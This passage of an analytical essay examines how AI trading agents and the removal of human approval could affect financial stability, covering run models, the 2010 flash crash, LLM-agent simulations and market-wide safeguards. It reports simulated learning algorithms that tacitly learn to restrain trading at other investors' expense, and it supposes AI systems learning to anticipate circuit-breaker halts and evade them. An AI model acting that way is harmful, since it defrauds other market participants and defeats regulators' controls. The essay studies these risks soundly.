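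The harm from keeping approval too long is easy to overlook because nobody has to explain it. An executive who removes approval the month before a large loss may lose her job, while one who keeps it five years too long will probably never hear about the loans a better system would have made. Waiting too long can also lead to an unplanned handover, if bored reviewers start accepting everything before the firm has set automatic limits.

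Knight Capital waited too long to automate the decision to stop its router. It left that decision to people watching a slow monitoring system, when a program could have made it in a second. The firm already had experience with automatic shutdowns, which one of its trading groups used for some strategies. A firm that is right to keep a person in charge of granting loans or choosing trades may still be wrong to rely on that person alone to stop the system.

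Central banks face a harder choice about whether to remove human approval. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours, and they warn that human approval of emergency lending could come too late or even make matters worse. They suggest lending facilities that start automatically when market indicators reach preset levels, with collateral requirements agreed beforehand. But a false trigger could commit billions in public money before any official had seen the reason, and central banks will have few real crises on which to test the trigger.

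## What changes when many firms remove human approval at once

Removing human approval can be sound for each firm and still make the market less stable, because no firm bears the consequences its own speed has for the others. Central banks prepare emergency lending because trouble at one firm can spread, but a firm deciding whether to remove human approval has much less reason to consider the rest of the market.

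Suppose ten firms of equal size face the same market shock. Each can gain $2 million by removing human approval, but each removal raises the chance of a crisis by 1.2 percentage points, and a crisis would cost every firm $50 million. A firm that removes approval adds $600,000 to its own expected losses and $5.4 million to those of the other nine, so it still has an expected net gain of $1.4 million. When all ten do the same, the chance of a crisis rises by 12 percentage points, and each firm gains $2 million but loses an expected $6 million. This can happen even if every firm prepared well for the change, and no firm would gain by restoring approval alone.

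### A model of a run

The 1.2 points in this example come from the model by Danielsson and Uthemann in which traders all decide at the same time whether to run or stay after a shock. The market has a strength θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches θ.

Staying costs *c*, such as interest on the money borrowed to finance a position, and pays *b* if there is no crisis. Running pays 0. If *b* is $10 million and *c* is $4 million, a trader who stays makes $6 million if there is no crisis and loses $4 million if there is one. Staying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of no crisis is above *c*/*b*, which is 40% in this example.

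That chance depends on what the other traders do. Each trader has a slightly different estimate of θ and runs if it falls below a cut-off. To a trader whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off, the share of the market that runs is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If everyone who runs gets out, a market of strength θ holds with probability θ, so the cut-off is 0.4. Markets fail if θ is below 0.4 and survive if it is above.

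As before, slower human traders who run succeed only with probability *p*. A failed run takes no money out of the market. If *p* is 0.7 and all the traders are human, only 70% get out even when everyone runs, so the threshold falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Now let a share μ of the traders be AI systems that always succeed. The threshold becomes

θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

When AI runs half the market, θ*, the strength below which a market fails in a shock, is 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.34. When AI runs the whole market, it is 0.40. A market of strength 0.30 would survive a shock if all its traders were human but would fail once AI's share passed about 17%. If every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of a crisis rises from 28% with only human traders to 40% with only AI, or 1.2 percentage points for each tenth of the market that moves to AI.

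### The assumptions behind the result

AI traders in this model have the same costs and rewards as human traders. Adding more of them makes the market more fragile only because more attempted withdrawals succeed. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that failed withdrawals do no damage. In a real market, a seller who is too slow to get out may still push the price down by trying. If failed withdrawals did as much harm as successful ones, the threshold would be 0.40 whatever the share of AI traders.

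The model also has no buyers, so it leaves out fast systems that would make the market stronger by buying when panic had pushed prices too low. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a successful run pays the same however many others run. Danielsson and Uthemann instead describe a race in which the first to sell get the best prices, which could make speed more dangerous than the formula suggests.

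When traders have only rough estimates of θ, some sell in a market that would have held, and others stay in one that fails. As AI makes these estimates more precise, the threshold stays the same, but traders either all sell or all stay. Such a market would be calmer on most days but would fail more suddenly.

Shared information can do more damage, because there may no longer be a single threshold. Suppose θ is 0.6, well above 0.40, and every AI system reads the same news report. Each system stays if it expects the others to stay and runs if it expects them to run, so the market could either hold or fail. In both cases, no system has a reason to act differently on its own, so the report may determine which outcome occurs, even if it is false.

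This could happen among humans too, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make it more likely. Many firms buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and regulations require them to collect similar data. The largest banks can afford to build their own AI systems, while mid-sized ones must choose from a few suppliers.

### The 2010 flash crash

The best-known example of algorithms destabilising a market came on May 6, 2010. According to a report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, a fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms traded many of the contracts back and forth with each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who would hold the contracts. The higher volume made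 the fund's algorithm sell faster.

The contract's price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange then paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Many individual shares fell further, partly because of firms' own safety controls. Their trading systems had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could assess the risk. The pauses protected each firm but also removed its offers to buy. Some staff decided to stay out of the market altogether, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny.

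Danielsson and Uthemann cite the crash as a case where even simple algorithms did harm by withdrawing from the market together. The crash is weaker evidence about the effects of removing human approval. The algorithms followed fixed rules, and prices mostly recovered within the hour. A person approving the fund's original order would have seen an ordinary attempt to reduce risk, although someone watching the order execute might have stopped it.

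### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Algorithms can also harm a market without crashing it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several traders who each have private information about an asset's value. If they compete, they trade heavily on this information, which moves the price close to the true value and leaves them with small profits. If they all hold back, the price moves less and each earns more, at the expense of other investors.

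Each simulated trader was a simple learning algorithm that kept a table of how profitable every possible trade had been in each situation, and updated it after every round. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, but they still learned to restrain their trading in one of two ways.

When there is little random trading, a large price move after news is a sign that someone traded heavily. The algorithms learned to trade lightly after moderate price moves and heavily after large ones. An algorithm that trades heavily for a quick gain therefore sets off a period of competition that reduces its later profits.

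When there is a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for this to work, and a flaw in how the algorithms learn takes over. A heavy trade sometimes loses money through bad luck, and the algorithm then stops trying it, so it rarely corrects the unlucky result. It does correct lucky results, because it repeats a heavy trade that did unusually well and soon learns the trade's true value. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

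Other investors lose the same money whether or not this behavior is called collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, fairly objects to the word because collusion means a secret agreement and there is none here. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder to police, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent.

Human approval would probably not help much, because each cautious order looks sensible by itself and a reviewer at one firm can't see that every other firm is being equally cautious. A regulator would have to compare trades across firms to detect this. The result comes from simulations of a basic kind of learning, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is in real markets.

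### Simulated withdrawals

The same kind of learning can also make algorithms withdraw too readily. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Withdrawing paid 1, while staying paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. Staying also paid less if many others withdrew, because the fund then had to sell assets at a discount. When θ was above 0.77, staying paid more on average whatever the others did.

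Trial-and-error algorithms often withdrew anyway. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws, but it pays nothing one time in five. In the simulation, each new result counted for a tenth of an algorithm's estimate. Five bad results in a row would cut an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, which is less than the 1 from withdrawing. Over 500,000 rounds, such a streak is almost certain. The algorithm then withdraws. Because it experiments less over time, it has little chance to learn that staying was better. This resembles the "artificial stupidity" in trading, except that here the algorithms lower their own payoffs.

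Anand and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek's R1. The model compared average payoffs, so the risk of getting nothing barely affected its choices. But when the best choice depended on what others did, copies of the model with identical instructions formed different expectations, and some withdrew while others stayed. This is some evidence that firms using the same model will not always act together, but it is limited because each copy made a single decision and could not watch the others.

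Language models did much worse when they had to decide repeatedly. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, ran simulations with seven models. In one simulation, 15 depositors could withdraw from a bank over 12 rounds. The bank would have survived if they had stayed, but it failed 77% of the time, and with four of the seven models it failed in every run. Borrowers who depended on lenders to renew their loans failed 83% of the time.

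These failure rates may be too high because each depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software then decided by chance. A depositor who states 5% in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, so mild caution alone could cause many withdrawals. Each simulation also used copies of one model, unlike a real market.

### Herding among language models

Other experiments suggest that wider use of advice from language models might lead to fewer price bubbles. In classic studies of herding, people get a private clue about an investment, see what others have chosen, and often follow the others even when their own clue points the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated such studies with language models and found that the models relied more on their own clues than people do.

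However, the models could be led to herd by explicit instructions to maximise profit. Herding can be rational. Suppose each investor gets a clue that is right 70% of the time. If two earlier investors each bought because of their own clue, and yours points to selling, the evidence still favours buying by 70% to 30%. Since a trading firm will normally tell its agent to make money, Hansen and Lee's more reassuring result may not apply to the agents that matter most.

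*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language models priced an asset close to its true value, while human traders regularly produced bubbles. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. Less disagreement helps avoid bubbles, but it also leaves fewer buyers when prices fall. If every agent values a share at $50 and bad news lowers that valuation to $40, nobody will buy at $45. A sudden fall to $40 is efficient if the new value is right, but it can still ruin traders who bought with borrowed money.

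*Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that the calm results may reflect the small variety of agents tested, since real markets will mix models from different companies with human traders. The results are also compatible with the view of Danielsson and Uthemann, who expect AI to reduce everyday price swings but make extreme events worse, because experiments on bubbles in ordinary conditions test only the first part of that prediction.

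In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will have language models manage simulated portfolios, compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more alike. In late August the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had posted no results on its pages.

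### The Bank of England's position

Little of this has happened yet, according to Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, she said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, but that this could change quickly. In April, she had written to a parliamentary committee that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

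She also said that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, including agents that shop and pay for consumers as well as agents that trade. Her point was that regulators may need better ways to govern agents and hold firms accountable. The remark is compatible with requiring approval for some actions, but it suggests that the Bank does not expect approval to be the main protection against a run.

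Breeden said the Bank's simulation work could explore market-wide guardrails. These might resemble circuit breakers or kill switches, and would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The work could also explore whether agents should consider public policy as well as their owners' profits.

An agent designed to protect the market would sometimes hold when its owner would rather sell, so no firm has much reason to adopt one alone. A charge on every trader who runs would have a similar effect without relying on goodwill. In the model, a charge of $1.2 million would lower the AI-only threshold from 0.40 to (4 − 1.2)/10 = 0.28, the same as in the all-human market. But traders who expect the charge may run early to avoid it.

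### What each safeguard would stop

A market-wide safeguard may have to deal with several kinds of trouble:

| Safeguard | One faulty system | Many systems making the same mistake | A run that each trader has good reason to join | Algorithms learning to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Limits the price move | Gives people time to find the mistake | Delays it, and may bring it forward | No effect |
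| Kill switch | Stops it | Stops the systems, but removes their buying too | Stops it only by halting most trading | Works only if someone has noticed |
| Diverse models | No effect | Makes it much less likely | Little effect | Unknown |
| Automated crisis facility | No effect | Supplies cash, at public risk | Can prevent it if traders know about it | No effect |

Circuit breakers pause trading when prices fall by a set amount. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. Anand and colleagues favour such halts partly because they work whatever kind of AI is trading. But traders may hurry to sell before a halt begins. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. It had closed the market early on two days, and many observers blamed it for making the selling worse. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI systems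 may learn to anticipate halts and move their selling to markets that are still open, though they give no example. A regulator could reduce this risk by coordinating halts across related markets.

With a kill switch, regulators could in principle stop every agent that uses one company's faulty model and let everyone else keep trading. They would need to know which firms use which models. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a register of the AI systems that firms use for critical functions. The main danger, as the flash crash shows, is that switching off many systems at once also removes buyers.

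Diversity among firms' systems makes shared mistakes less likely. Suppose ten firms' systems each have a 5% chance of wrongly selling everything after a shock, and it takes six of them to cause a crash. The chance of a crash is about three in a million if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if all ten always make the same mistake. With different models trained on the same data, the chance would be somewhere in between. Diversity helps much less in a real run, because ten different systems can all correctly predict that the others are about to sell.

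An automated crisis facility deals with that case directly. Suppose a central bank promises to replace withdrawn money up to 12% of the market. A market of strength θ can then survive withdrawals of up to θ + 0.12, and the AI-only threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The promise must be public, because traders who don't know about it will all run whenever θ is below 0.40, and 12% will not be enough. This is an argument against the vagueness that central banks usually prefer. But a reliable promise of rescue also encourages traders to borrow more, which would weaken the market before the next shock.

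Traders can also agree beforehand not to run. In the simulations by Fu and colleagues, letting depositors form coalitions whose members could leave only after giving notice cut bank failures from 77% to 26%. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early. Some real funds similarly require investors to give notice before withdrawing. A regulator could not simply forbid agents to cooperate, because that would block agreements that protect the market as well as the exploitative coordination that Dou and colleagues found.

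### Whether human approval would slow a run

In the model, approval slows a run only if most firms keep it. If all ten firms require approval and so act at human speed, the threshold is 0.28. If nine remove it and one keeps it, the threshold is 0.388, barely below the 0.40 in an AI-only market. The firm that keeps approval makes the market very slightly safer for its competitors, but it fails to get out 30% of the time when it tries, which costs it an average of $1.2 million in a crisis.

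Even if every firm kept human approval, the delay would prevent a run only if something changed in the meantime. If AI systems at every firm propose selling at 10:00 and reviewers take 20 minutes to decide, the run will start at 10:20 unless the central bank announces a rescue or a reviewer learns something new before then. A reviewer who reads only the same headline as the AI adds no information, but one who telephones the bank at the centre of a rumour may learn that the rumour is false. Private information of this kind makes herding less likely.

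Human decisions can also be fast. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, and the bank failed.

Approval can also make a run worse by delaying buyers. If one fund's AI sells at once while another fund's purchase waits ten minutes for a signature, the price falls further than it would have without the wait. Firms could avoid this by requiring approval for large sales in a falling market but not for purchases. A regulator would probably have to impose such a rule on all firms, since a firm that adopted it alone would be among the last to sell.

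A market-wide halt gives people time to think without putting any one firm at a disadvantage. AI could trade alone on ordinary days, and after a halt a person at each firm could decide whether to resume selling. That would use human judgment when it is most likely to help, but it would not guarantee that anyone buys. In 2010, staff at many firms had time to think after their systems stopped, and some decided to stay out of the market.
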